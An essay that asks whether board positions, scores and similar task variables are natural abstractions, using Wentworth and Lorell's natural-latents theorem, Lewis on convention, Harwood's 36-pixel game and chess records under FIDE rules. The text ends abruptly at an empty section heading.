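# Whether game states, scores and similar task variables are natural abstractions

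## The question and what would count as an answer

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds roughly that the world can be summarized compactly in certain ways and that very different learners will all come to use those summaries. Temperature is the standard example. A gas has too many particles to track, but one number covers most of what matters about it from a distance, and an alien physicist would presumably arrive at the same number. Games and graded tasks are a harder test because people invented them. People describe and judge such tasks using quantities like a board position, a score or a win (task variables, for short). It is unclear whether any capable learner would find these quantities, or whether they are human conventions that a learner could do without.

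In a chess endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on g8 and a bishop on c6. Chess teachers usually count a rook as five points, a bishop as three and a pawn as one, so White is ahead by six to three. If a mind that had never seen the rules of chess watched a few million games and tried to guess each next move, would it come to use the position, and would it come to use the six-to-three point count?

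In chess, the position seems more likely than the piece values to be a natural abstraction. The possible next moves depend on where the pieces stand, so an observer who loses track of a bishop will soon predict moves that no bishop could make. The piece values seem more like a teaching aid, since they appear nowhere in the rules and a teacher who valued the bishop at three and a half points would do no visible harm. The contrast is weaker than it looks, though, because the side with more points tends to win, and an observer who wanted to predict results might well invent a similar measure. The position also depends on convention, since it matters only because people agreed on how the pieces move. Going further requires defining "natural" and "conventional", which turn out not to be opposites.

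### Three claims in one hypothesis

The reference page *Natural Abstraction* takes the usual wording of the hypothesis from a post called *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. That wording packs together three claims:

- For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than the system itself, so compact summaries exist.
- A wide variety of learners will end up using roughly these summaries.
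- The summaries are the ones that humans already have as concepts.

One of these can hold without the others. An environment could have a compact summary that no learner uses, or many similar machines could share a summary that humans lack. Task variables match human concepts almost automatically, because humans wrote the scoring rules, so that match is weak evidence. The answer depends mainly on whether the environment provides the summary and whether other learners pick it up.

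There is decent evidence that learners converge on something. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) points to babies, who can learn a new word from a handful of examples and so must have largely worked out the candidate meanings beforehand. It also cites the human-readable structure that researchers find inside neural networks, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024) which suggests that different modern networks largely share their internal representations. That last finding is now in some dispute. Maria Brbic's group at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, re-examined what the similarity scores in such comparisons mean and found a more complex picture, according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* In any case, a general similarity between two networks is weak evidence about any one variable, because they could represent nearly everything on a chessboard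 the same way and still represent the points differently.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell make "natural summary" checkable by imagining two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same observations $X_1, \dots, X_n$. Each explains the observations with hidden variables (latents), and they may have chosen quite different ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine made famous the worry that two theories can agree on every prediction and have nothing in common internally. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob has chosen.

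The answer takes two conditions on a latent $\Lambda$. Mediation means that the observations are independent of each other for anyone who knows $\Lambda$:

$$P[X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_n = x_n \mid \Lambda = \lambda] = \prod_j P[X_j = x_j \mid \Lambda = \lambda]$$

Whatever one observation reveals about another has to go through $\Lambda$. Redundancy means that each observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

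$$\Lambda = f_j(X_j) \text{ for every } j, \quad \text{or, approximately,} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_j) \le \epsilon$$

The entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing only $X_j$. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Temperature is one, to a good approximation. Here the observations are the detailed states of several chunks of a gas at equilibrium, each much bigger than a molecule and not too close to the others. Redundancy holds because any one chunk yields a very precise estimate of the temperature. Mediation holds because chaos scrambles nearly everything else, so once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk give you almost no information about the details of another.

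A variable can meet one condition without the other. Suppose White has the same single bishop at moves 20 and 30 of a chess game. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, so either position reveals that colour, which makes it redundant. But the colour doesn't mediate between the two positions, because they share much more information, such as which pawns are blocked. The complete position at move 20 does mediate, trivially, because once it is known, the position at move 30 adds no information about it. But it isn't redundant, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the position at move 30.

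A natural latent does not always exist. Three flips of a coin of unknown bias are independent given the bias, but a single flip reveals very little about the bias, and no other candidate works better. With two batches of a thousand flips each, the bias becomes approximately natural, because each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it. So whether a variable is natural depends on how one divides the observations. This matters for board games, since no single square reveals what is on the other sixty-three.

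The main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the observations, and another latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant across them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Wentworth and Lorell explain it in terms of information flow. Information can pass between $X_1$ and $X_2$ only through $\Lambda$, and both contain all the information about $\Lambda'$, so that information must have passed through $\Lambda$. The exact case with two observations has a short proof. Given any value of $\Lambda$, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, while redundancy makes $\Lambda'$ a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$. $\Lambda'$ is then independent of itself given $\Lambda$, so it can take only one value for each value of $\Lambda$.

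Small errors do only small damage. With two observations, the mediation error $\epsilon_{med}$ is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share given $\Lambda$, and with a redundancy error of at most $\epsilon_{red}$ for each observation,

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

The terms come from splitting the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains once $\Lambda$ is known into two parts. The first part would remain even after observing $X_1$, and is at most $\epsilon_{red}$. The second is the information that $X_1$ shares with $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$. Since $\Lambda'$ is nearly a function of $X_2$, this second part can exceed the information that $X_1$ shares with $X_2$ given $\Lambda$, which is $\epsilon_{med}$, by at most another $\epsilon_{red}$.

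Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it a thousand times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of a thousand flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch nearly always reveals the median of the first, except when the coin is close to fair. On average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, out of the one bit it contains.

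If Alice uses a natural latent, any mediator that Bob might use determines it, because a natural latent is redundant. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially mediates. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and of $X_2$ alone, which means it is redundant.

### Limits of the theorem

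The guarantee is strong, but it applies only to agents who already make the same predictions about the observations and divide those observations up in the same way. Two players of very different strength don't make exactly the same predictions. Bob's latents must also explain all the interaction between the observations. An agent that tracks only what it needs to win may never model all of that interaction, in which case the theorem doesn't cover it.

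The guarantee is that Alice's variable can be computed from Bob's, but Bob may never compute it. He might store the state of every molecule in a gas and never think about its temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest why real systems would tend to use natural latents. A predictor with an internal bottleneck would tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a natural latent is the smallest. A reasoner that must not rely on any single input has reason to track whatever is redundant across inputs. The paper offers these as plausible expectations, without a proof.

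The theorem doesn't cover wanting, either. Bob can know the temperature of a gas precisely without caring what it is. The difference between knowing and caring is obvious for a gas, but for a score it is a large part of the question. Some critics of the hypothesis, in *Abstractions are not Natural* and elsewhere, object that a system's goals already shape which concepts it forms.

### How a convention can be natural

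The standard account of convention comes from a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats it as arguably the received view. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and could do so in more than one way. For example, some groups greet by shaking hands and others by bowing, and either works as long as the group settles on one.

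His definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, has five clauses. A regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if

1. all the members follow it;
2. each of them expects the others to follow it;
3. they have about the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. each prefers general conformity, given that practically everyone else conforms;
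5. there is an incompatible regularity for which each would have had the same preference, had practically everyone else followed that one instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In short, a convention is a rule that people follow because others do, and a different rule would have worked as well.

Lewis's account of convention applies to chess mainly in its last clause, that things could have been otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrei Marmor agrees that the rules of chess are conventions but denies that they solve a coordination problem, because chess players aren't trying to coordinate with each other as drivers are. He calls such rules constitutive conventions because they help to define what playing chess is. Cailin O'Connor and others doubt that there is a sharp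 line around convention and treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. That seems right for games. The bishop could easily have been given a different move, but a game in which the positions of the pieces didn't matter would hardly be a board game.

The side of the road on which people drive is almost purely a convention. An observer who doesn't know the local rule can learn it by watching the cars at either of two street corners in the same country, so the rule is redundant. Once the observer knows the rule, the side that cars keep to at one corner tells them nothing more about the side cars keep to at the other, so the rule mediates. Driving side is therefore a natural latent over that aspect of the traffic. The rule can be both conventional and natural because it is conventional in that drivers could have done otherwise, and natural in that their actual behaviour produces these observations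 whatever concepts the observer uses.

Reading a convention off people's behaviour can take some effort in practice. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* takes from Robert Sugden's work the point that a newcomer to a country may find it surprisingly hard to work out whether a driving convention is in operation, and which one. The difficulty is in learning the convention, which is still present in the traffic.

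The fact that people invented chess doesn't settle whether a chess position, or a win, is natural for those who observe chess. It does limit the claim to minds that encounter the game in some form. A sensible version of the hypothesis wouldn't predict that other minds have the game's variables, because they have no reason to.

### Shared, but perhaps only convergent

Even if many learners share a variable, it doesn't follow that the world's structure alone led them to it. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post, makes this argument using an analogy to convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins look alike because they all had to move through water quickly and with little energy. But the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look nothing like sharks. Similarly, learners come to share an abstraction when they face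 similar data and pressures, above all the pressure to compress, and when there are few good solutions. The convergence may be real and useful but still disappear when the architecture or training changes.

The post's best evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people would, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make it label an apple as a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on the same image at several resolutions at once. To fool these, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise, such as recolouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. Something close to the human concept could therefore be learned from the photographs, but it took a particular kind of learner to do so.

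In the comments on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, several readers said they couldn't see a clear difference between natural and convergent abstractions. One wrote that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics that makes flight possible are two sides of the same phenomenon. Another reply was that the relevant pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to practically every learner. If those pressures are enough to produce convergence, the distinction between "convergent" and "natural" disappears. Another commenter suggested that systems trained on chess would probably share many representations, while representations of a strategy game like Age of Empires would depend more on accidents of learning, because a player can break that game down in many ways.

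The objection seems about half right. The two readings predict the same thing if we look at only one kind of learner. Their predictions differ if we hold the environment constant and change the learner's architecture, training data or training pressure. A variable that stands out because of the environment's structure should survive most such changes, while a merely convergent one may disappear. Board games are worth studying partly because very different programs have learned the same games.

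### Five kinds of variable and four questions

The phrase "task variable" covers quite a mixture:

- the state, meaning where the pieces stand plus whatever else affects what can happen next, such as whose turn it is;
- the legal moves in that state;
- an evaluation, meaning an estimate of how well one side is doing, like the six-to-three above;
- a score, meaning points that the rules or a grader award;
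- the outcome, which is a win, a loss or a draw.

There is no reason to expect the same answer for game states, scores and all similar task variables. Someone watching a game needs something like its state to predict the next move, while the outcome may matter only to the players.

People who say that a program "knows the score" can also mean quite different things by it. Four questions help to keep them apart.

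1. Does the environment fix the variable? The test is whether a learner could recover it from what it observes, or whether several incompatible versions would fit the same observations equally well. A natural latent passes in the strictest sense.
2. Does the learner represent it, so that someone could read its value from the learner's internal activity?
3. Does the learner use it, so that its behaviour would change if the internal value changed?
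4. Does the learner aim at it, choosing actions because they bring the variable about?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. A network can carry information that its later computation doesn't use, and a weather forecaster can use air pressure to make predictions without wanting it to be higher.

### Reading a variable and editing it

To find out whether a network represents a variable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable's value from the network's activations (the long lists of numbers it computes with). They feed the network many positions and, for each one, record the activations $h$ and the variable's true value, such as what stands on c6. The simplest probe is linear. It computes $w_k \cdot h + b_k$ for each possible value $k$ (empty, white rook, black bishop and so on) and picks the value with the largest result. If the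 probe does well on positions it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the variable in an easily readable form.

A probe may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. A large enough classifier could reconstruct a chess position from the list of moves alone, so its success would be no evidence about the network. Experimenters therefore keep probes small and often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. Even with these precautions, a positive result establishes only that the information is present in the network.

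Showing that the network uses a variable requires an intervention. The experimenter edits the activations so that the probe would now read a different value, for example an empty c6 where the bishop was, and then lets the rest of the network run. If the network uses its record of that square, the bishop's moves should disappear from its predictions, and the moves of other pieces should stay the same except where the bishop had been in the way. An edit of the same size in a random direction is a useful comparison, because almost any large disturbance will change the output. The best-known experiments of this kind edit the representation of the Othello board in networks that predict moves.

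Neither tool can establish what a network is aiming for. Successfully editing a network's estimate of who is winning would show that the estimate affects its moves, but not whether the network is trying to win or predicting what a player in that situation would do. Distinguishing these requires situations in which the variable is separated from the things that normally correlate with it, so that the network's behaviour has to follow one or the other.

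A failed probe can also mislead, because a learner may hold the same information in another form. For example, it may list a position piece by piece where the experimenter listed it square by square. The original can be recovered from such a recoding, but the change of form can still make a linear probe fail. For instance, no linear classifier can compute whether two on-off values match, even though the values determine the answer.

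A coarsening is a summary that merges cases the original keeps apart, so the original can't be recovered from it. A score of six to three is a coarsening of the position, since a huge number of arrangements share it. A win is a coarsening of the final score in any game where winning by one point counts the same as winning by fifty. The theorem about natural latents shows that two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so each is a recoding of the other. It also shows that every mediator is either a recoding of the natural latent or something finer, from which the natural latent can be computed. So when a network seems to lack a variable that people use, it matters a great deal whether the network has recoded the same information, kept more detailed information, or lost the distinction.

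## A 36-pixel game with two different scores

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post from November 2024, Alfred Harwood invented a small game to argue that a learner's goals determine which concepts it forms. The game has a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. An agent sees the whole grid and controls a cursor, which starts in the top left corner. At each step, the agent can move the cursor one square or flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the agent receives a score and the game restarts with a random pattern.

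Agent A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A perfect score is easy, since a cursor that snakes through the rows reaches all 36 pixels in 35 moves. A's program could decide which pixels to flip with 72 rules, two for each pixel, depending on whether it is white or black. Or it could divide the board into a top half and a bottom half and use only four rules. Harwood expects training to produce the 72-rule program if it doesn't penalise length, and the four-rule program if it does. Only the four-rule program uses the two halves as a concept, although a reader could work them out from the 72 rules.

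Agent B has the same view, controls and pressure to be brief as Agent A. It gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Harwood suspects that B would form concepts of the rim and the inner square but never of the two halves, while A would do the reverse. He didn't train either agent, but his prediction is plausible because dividing the board into halves wouldn't help B.

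Harwood claims more broadly that learners converge only if they have similar senses, environments, limits on memory and computation, and goals. If so, shared concepts come almost entirely from similarities between the learners. For example, an agent with a colour camera may form the concept "blue" while an otherwise identical agent with a black-and-white camera doesn't. Humans eventually learned what honeybees communicate by dancing, but it took years of study by people who cared about the answer. He warns that a hypothesis with all four conditions comes close to saying that identical systems form identical concepts.

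### How the two scores are related

The calculations below do not come from Harwood's post or its replies, but they require little more than the rules of the game. The two goals divide the board into four regions.

| Region | Pixels | A wants | B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, inner square | 8 | black | black |
| Top half, rim | 10 | black | white |
| Bottom half, inner square | 8 | white | black |
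| Bottom half, rim | 10 | white | white |

The agents agree about 18 pixels and disagree about the other 18. Let $a$ be the number of agreed pixels that have the colour both agents want, and $d$ the number of disputed pixels that have the colour A wants. Then

$$S_A = a + d, \qquad S_B = a + (18 - d).$$

On a random board, $a$ and $d$ are independent and equally variable, so the covariance of the two scores is $\mathrm{Var}(a) - \mathrm{Var}(d) = 0$. Someone who learns that A's score is unusually high should still expect B's to be 18, the average. Perfect play by A also leaves B with exactly 18. The scores aren't fully independent, though, because their sum, $2a + 18$, is always even, which means they are either both odd or both even.

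Agents with very different goals can still need the same concepts. Suppose a third agent, C, wants the opposite of A, with white on top and black below. They disagree about every pixel, and C's score is always 36 minus A's, yet both need the concepts of the top and bottom halves. Similarly, White and Black in chess care about the same results but want opposite ones. So Harwood's condition of similar goals is too strong. It would be enough for the goals to depend on the same distinctions.

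Neither score is a natural latent of the random board. The pixels are independent, and they remain independent given a constant (a variable with only one possible value), so a constant is a mediator. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, every mediator determines every redundant variable, and a constant can determine only another constant. The random board therefore has no natural latent that contains any information. Grouping the pixels into larger chunks doesn't change this, because the chunks have no hidden bias in common, unlike chunks of flips of a biased coin.

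A's score fails both conditions. Seeing one pixel reduces the uncertainty about the score only from about 3.63 bits to 3.61, so the score is far from redundant. Knowing the score also makes the otherwise independent pixels depend on each other. For example, if A's score is 35 and the first pixel is wrong, all the others must be right.

This makes the random board an odd place to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, whose first claim is that most systems have compact summaries. The game is a good counterexample to the idea that every useful concept is natural. It doesn't count against the weaker idea that some concepts are natural, which Harwood lists as one way to rescue the hypothesis. He asks which concepts those would be, and offers to design a system that lacks whichever concept someone proposes.

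Temperature is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than a score is, because chaos in a gas scrambles the other information about it. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), a conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto suggests that pressure would be useless to someone who cares only about the position of one particle in a gas. Wentworth answers that pressure, volume and temperature are still the only useful information for predicting that position much later, unless one can measure the particles with extreme precision. The pixel board has no such chaos. A pixel keeps its colour until someone flips it, so an agent can pursue a goal about any set of pixels.

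### What a more general agent would need

Wentworth replied to Harwood in the comments that he doesn't think learners need similar goals or constraints to converge. If learners that differed in these ways failed to converge, he says, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But the goals do have to reward fairly general capabilities, and the learners have to acquire them. In his view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of them, while a narrow agent uses a subset. Having similar senses matters less as capabilities grow. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for instance, but they came to need both concepts. He says an agent could also do without natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data.

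By this standard, A and B are about as narrow as agents can be, so the difference between them doesn't count against the hypothesis. That is fair, but one could blame narrowness for almost any failure to converge. Wentworth says the hypothesis still predicts that weaker agents will use abstractions from a discrete set, not a continuum of slightly different ones.

Scores do badly on this test. There are $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, scores of the same type as A's, one for each pattern an agent might want. Changing the target colour of one pixel gives a score that correlates at 0.94 with the original, and on a larger board the correlation would be closer to 1. A's score is easier to describe than its neighbours, but otherwise nothing about the board singles it out. In his reply, Wentworth in effect concedes that the hypothesis gives no reason to expect agents to share an arbitrary score.

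The reply is more convincing about the state of the game. In his conversation with Soto, Wentworth imagines a game whose players find out only late what counts as winning. Early on, it makes sense for them to gather resources and information that could help with whatever the goal turns out to be. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) formalizes a version of this idea. An agent receives some information about a system, chooses what to store while keeping its memory as small as possible, and only then learns which game it has to play. If the possible games are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different play in at least one of them, the smallest memory that still allows optimal play contains exactly the agent's probability distribution over the states of the system.

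In a pixel version of this, an agent looks at a random board, the board disappears, and someone later asks for a score. An agent that expects only questions about A's score can store that one number, which takes about 3.6 bits on average. If the question may be about A's score or B's, it needs both $a$ and $d$, or about 6.3 bits. If the question may be about any of the 69 billion scores, the agent has to remember the whole board, which takes 36 bits, because two scores whose targets differ at one pixel together reveal that pixel's colour. As the range of tasks widens, agents do come to need the same information, as Wentworth expects, but that information is the state. They don't need to store A's score or any other separately, because they can calculate it from the board.

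A related result concerns the rules by which the state changes. Harwood had asked whether anyone had proved that successful agents must use particular abstractions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something close to this. Their environments have states and actions but no built-in reward. The agent receives goals that may require several steps in order, and for every goal of up to $n$ steps it must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices alone, an experimenter can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

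$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate gets better as the agent becomes able to handle longer goals.

The method offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that flipping a pixel worked only 70% of the time. The experimenter could tell the agent to move right first to bet that at most $k$ of its next 100 flips will work, or down first to bet that more than $k$ will. A good agent switches from down to right when $k$ reaches about 70, and the switch reveals the probability. The method fails for some agents that are good only at goals they must reach on the very next step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at all such goals without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

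The theorem covers agents that are competent at many goals, so it doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only A's score. It also takes the list of states as given and recovers the rules of the game, without involving scores. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. He also showed that the agent only needs to handle goals with two alternatives, at least if it doesn't randomise. But he notes that the result for partly hidden states depends on defining the goals in terms of the underlying states. An agent whose goals concern only what it observes can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. Harwood is partly right even about general agents, because what they must know still depends on what their goals are about.

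### When someone plays for the score

Another commenter on Harwood's post argued that the answer depends on what counts as "nature". If nature is only the board, then none of the regions is natural, because the halves, the rim and the inner square all come from the scores. If nature also includes the agents, or at least their goals, then the two halves are natural whenever A is playing, and the rim and inner square are natural whenever B is. If both play on the same board, A has a reason to learn B's regions to predict what B will do. The commenter considered this a clean counterexample to Harwood's claim that shared concepts require similar goals.

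It is a good counterexample, although A may not need B's regions very much. Once the 18 agreed pixels have the right colour, the two scores always add up to 54, so the agents are competing over the 18 disputed pixels. A could compete well by circling the board and correcting whatever looks wrong, without knowing B's goal. Learning that goal would let A skip the 18 agreed pixels, which B never spoils. Even then, A might store the disputed pixels simply as the ones that don't stay the way it left them. That list and A's own target together are a recoding of B's goal.

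Suppose the pixels and scores are the same as before, but now one agent, equally likely to be A or B, plays perfectly for its own score, and a spectator sees only the final board. Any one of the 18 disputed pixels reveals which goal the agent pursued. Once the spectator knows the goal, the colours of all 18 are certain, so no pixel adds any information about another. The goal is therefore redundant and a mediator, which makes it an exact natural latent over the disputed pixels.

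Whether the goal is an exact natural latent over the whole board depends on how the spectator divides the board up. It isn't one over individual pixels, because the 18 agreed pixels end up the same whoever plays and so carry no information about the goal. It is one over the six columns, since each column contains three disputed pixels. The six rows don't give an exact natural latent, because the bottom row ends up white in either case.

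The result also holds if the agent sometimes plays badly. Suppose it leaves each pixel wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Observing a single disputed pixel then reduces the uncertainty about the goal from one bit to about 0.47 bits. Observing all nine disputed pixels in the left half of the board reduces it to less than 0.005 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into chunks for the same reason.

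However, this natural latent contains much less information than a scoring rule. It is a single bit, A or B, which a spectator could store as the colour of the top left corner without thinking about halves or rims. After perfect play, A's score contains the same bit, since it is 36 if A played and 18 if B did. To predict the final board, the spectator must also know the two target patterns, but could remember them as pictures. Other observers who meet the theorem's conditions can work out which goal the agent pursued, but may not describe it as its designer did.

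The result also depends on there being few possible goals. If the player is equally likely to want any of the $2^{36}$ patterns, the final pixels are again independent, and a single board has no natural latent that contains any information. If the same player, with the same goal, plays a second perfect game from a new random board, both games end in the same pattern, and you can read the whole pattern from either final board. The target pattern is therefore an exact natural latent over the two final boards and contains 36 bits of information, although someone who saw only one of those boards couldn't tell it from a random one.

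## A chess position recorded in several places at once

The target pattern in the pixel game became easy to read once the same player had produced it twice. In tournament chess, the repetition comes from several people and devices recording the same game. The game below is invented.

White and Black have each made 24 moves. Each player has written down all of both players' moves on a score sheet, as the international chess federation's Laws of Chess require (FIDE, 2022). Sensors in the board send the moves to the organiser's computer, which stores only the latest position. Two photographers have just taken pictures of the board from opposite sides and cropped them to its edges.

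Unlike a single square, each of these records covers the whole board, so we can treat the records as the separate observations.

### What each pair of records has in common

Either photograph shows which piece stands on which square, so this placement is redundant. The placement doesn't quite mediate between them, because the photographs also share the lighting in the hall and the style of the chess set. A natural latent over the two photographs would have to include those details as well.

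The two score sheets share the whole list of moves. The handwriting differs, and so may the letters, since a French player can write F (for *fou*) where an English player writes B for a bishop. Once you know the moves, though, you learn very little more about one sheet from the other, so the list is close to a natural latent. The placement of the pieces is a coarsening of the list, because playing through the list produces the placement, but different lists can produce the same one. For example, 1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6 and 1. c4 e6 2. d4 d5 leave the same pieces on the same squares.

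A photograph and a score sheet share almost no information except the placement of the pieces. The sheet doesn't record the lighting, and the photograph adds nothing about the earlier moves beyond what the placement reveals. The placement alone is therefore very nearly a natural latent for this pair.

The same game therefore has different natural latents depending on which records an observer compares. But the placement is redundant across every pair of records, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any variable that mediates between any two records determines the placement.

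Redundancy requires only that the placement be a function of each record, however hard that function is to compute. Chess notation usually gives just the piece and the square it arrives on. To read "Nf3", you have to know which knight could have reached f3, so someone who didn't know how knights move couldn't read the score sheet. They could probably learn to read it from enough score sheets with matching photographs, but the theorem doesn't specify how many they would need.

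### What the Laws count as a position

A photograph of a chessboard shows only the kind and colour of the piece on each square. FIDE counts two positions as the same only if these match, the same player has the move, and all the pieces have the same possible moves.

The arrangement of pieces on the board doesn't always show whether a player may castle. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook goes to the square that the king has just crossed. A player can never castle after moving the king, and can't castle with a rook that has moved. If White's king steps from e1 to e2 and later returns, the board may look the same as before, but White can no longer castle. The *en passant* rule also depends on history. When a pawn has just advanced two squares, an enemy pawn beside it may capture it as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move.

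These additions are small, about eight bits in total at most and usually far less. The side to move adds at most one bit, and the castling rights (for each king with each of its two rooks) add at most four. A pawn open to *en passant* capture could be on any of eight files, or there could be no such pawn, so this adds at most $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits.

Suppose the organiser's log stores all this along with the placement of the pieces. The log and a score sheet then have exactly the legal position in common, so the legal position is a natural latent over the two. But this is partly because the log's programmer had the Laws in mind.

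Even the legal position doesn't determine how the game may continue. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each player has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. After five occurrences, or 75 such moves by each player, the game is drawn without a claim. Applying these rules requires the game's history only since the last capture or pawn move, because no earlier position can recur after that.

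In the table, each variable can be calculated from the one below it.

| Variable | What it adds to the one above | Records that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | | A photograph and a score sheet |
| Legal position | Side to move, castling rights, *en passant* | The log and a score sheet |
| State for all the drawing rules | Repetitions, and moves since the last capture or pawn move | No pair in this example |
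| List of moves | The rest of the history | Two score sheets |

### How much two imperfect photographs settle

Real photographs are sometimes hard to read. Suppose that an expert who sees only one of them gets the placement wrong 1% of the time, perhaps because a queen hides a pawn, and that there are 30 plausible alternatives to any reading. Both figures are invented. The uncertainty that remains after seeing photograph $X_j$ then has two parts, which are whether the reading is wrong and, if so, which alternative is right. Writing $\Lambda'$ for the placement,

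$$H(\Lambda' \mid X_j) \le h(0.01) + 0.01 \log_2 30 \approx 0.081 + 0.049 = 0.13 \text{ bits},$$

where $h(0.01)$ is the entropy of an event with a probability of 1%. This is an upper bound because some alternatives may be likelier than others.

The theorem allows a total error of the mediation error plus two redundancy errors, so any exact mediator between the photographs must determine the placement to within about 0.26 bits. One observer might use a three-dimensional model of the scene to explain why the photographs match, and another might use a list of pieces or a history of the game. You could calculate the placement almost completely from any of these explanations.

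For comparison, if the players had chosen between two equally good moves at each of the 48 turns so far, the list of moves would contain 48 bits. Different lists can lead to the same placement, so the placement would contain somewhat less, but still tens of bits. The remaining uncertainty is around a hundredth of that.

Wentworth and Lorell ask readers, as an exercise, to track the two redundancy errors separately in their coin example. If we do the same here and the log contains no errors, only the photograph contributes a redundancy error, and the bound for that pair falls to 0.13 bits.

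### When two records share an error

Agreement between records is good evidence about the game only if their errors are independent. Suppose that each score sheet, like each photograph, leads to a wrong placement 1% of the time, and that the 30 possible wrong placements are equally likely. If the players make their mistakes independently, both sheets will lead to the same wrong placement only about once in 300,000 games.

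But players don't always keep their sheets independently. A player with less than five minutes left may stop recording moves, unless the clock adds at least 30 seconds a move. Once either player's time runs out, the player who stopped recording has to bring their sheet up to date, and FIDE allows them to use the opponent's sheet. If Black wrote that the wrong rook moved to d1 and White copies this, both sheets lead to the same wrong placement. With copying, this happens once in 100 games, instead of once in 300,000 when the sheets are kept independently.

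The true placement no longer mediates between what the two sheets imply, because the sheets also share Black's mistakes. The exact natural latent is now the placement according to Black's sheet. The true placement leaves a mediation error of about 0.13 bits on average, which is small only because most games contain no such mistake. In a game that does contain one, both sheets lead to a placement that never occurred on the board. Comparing the sheets more carefully won't help, but a photograph would, because its errors have different causes.

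FIDE uses similar reasoning in its rules for games between blind and sighted players, who may use two boards. If the boards differ but the players' written records agree, the player who wrote down the right move but made the wrong one must correct their board. If the records also differ, the players go back to the point where the records agree.

### Rules that create the activity

The right to castle comes from the rules of chess, not from the physical pieces. In a world without chess, the same wooden figures could stand on the same squares and a camera could photograph them, but nobody could castle. A distinction that the philosopher John Searle drew in 1969 between two kinds of rules helps explain this. Some rules regulate an activity that would exist without them, as table manners regulate eating. Constitutive rules create the activity, and the rules of chess are a standard example. They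 often have the form "X counts as Y in context C", so a certain piece of wood counts as a bishop in a game of chess.

Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala object that constitutive rules reduce to regulative rules of the form "Do X". One could tell people to move pieces of a certain shape along diagonals without defining a bishop. Searle replies in *Status functions and institutional facts* that such theories leave out the rights and obligations that come with a status. In a separate paper, *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, Hindriks accepts that the distinction between the two kinds of rule is linguistic, but argues that constitutive rules make an underlying reality apparent.

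Someone who only wants to predict moves would lose little by accepting the reduction. They could learn when players castle by noticing whether the king or rook has moved, which squares are occupied and which ones the opponent attacks. The idea of a right becomes useful when a player makes an illegal move. The arbiter then restores the earlier position and gives the opponent two extra minutes, and a second illegal move by the same player usually loses the game. But an outsider could learn this pattern too by watching enough tournaments. Searle's account gives a good reason why castling rights exist only where people play chess, but a stranger to the game could still discover them.

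### Chess in other materials

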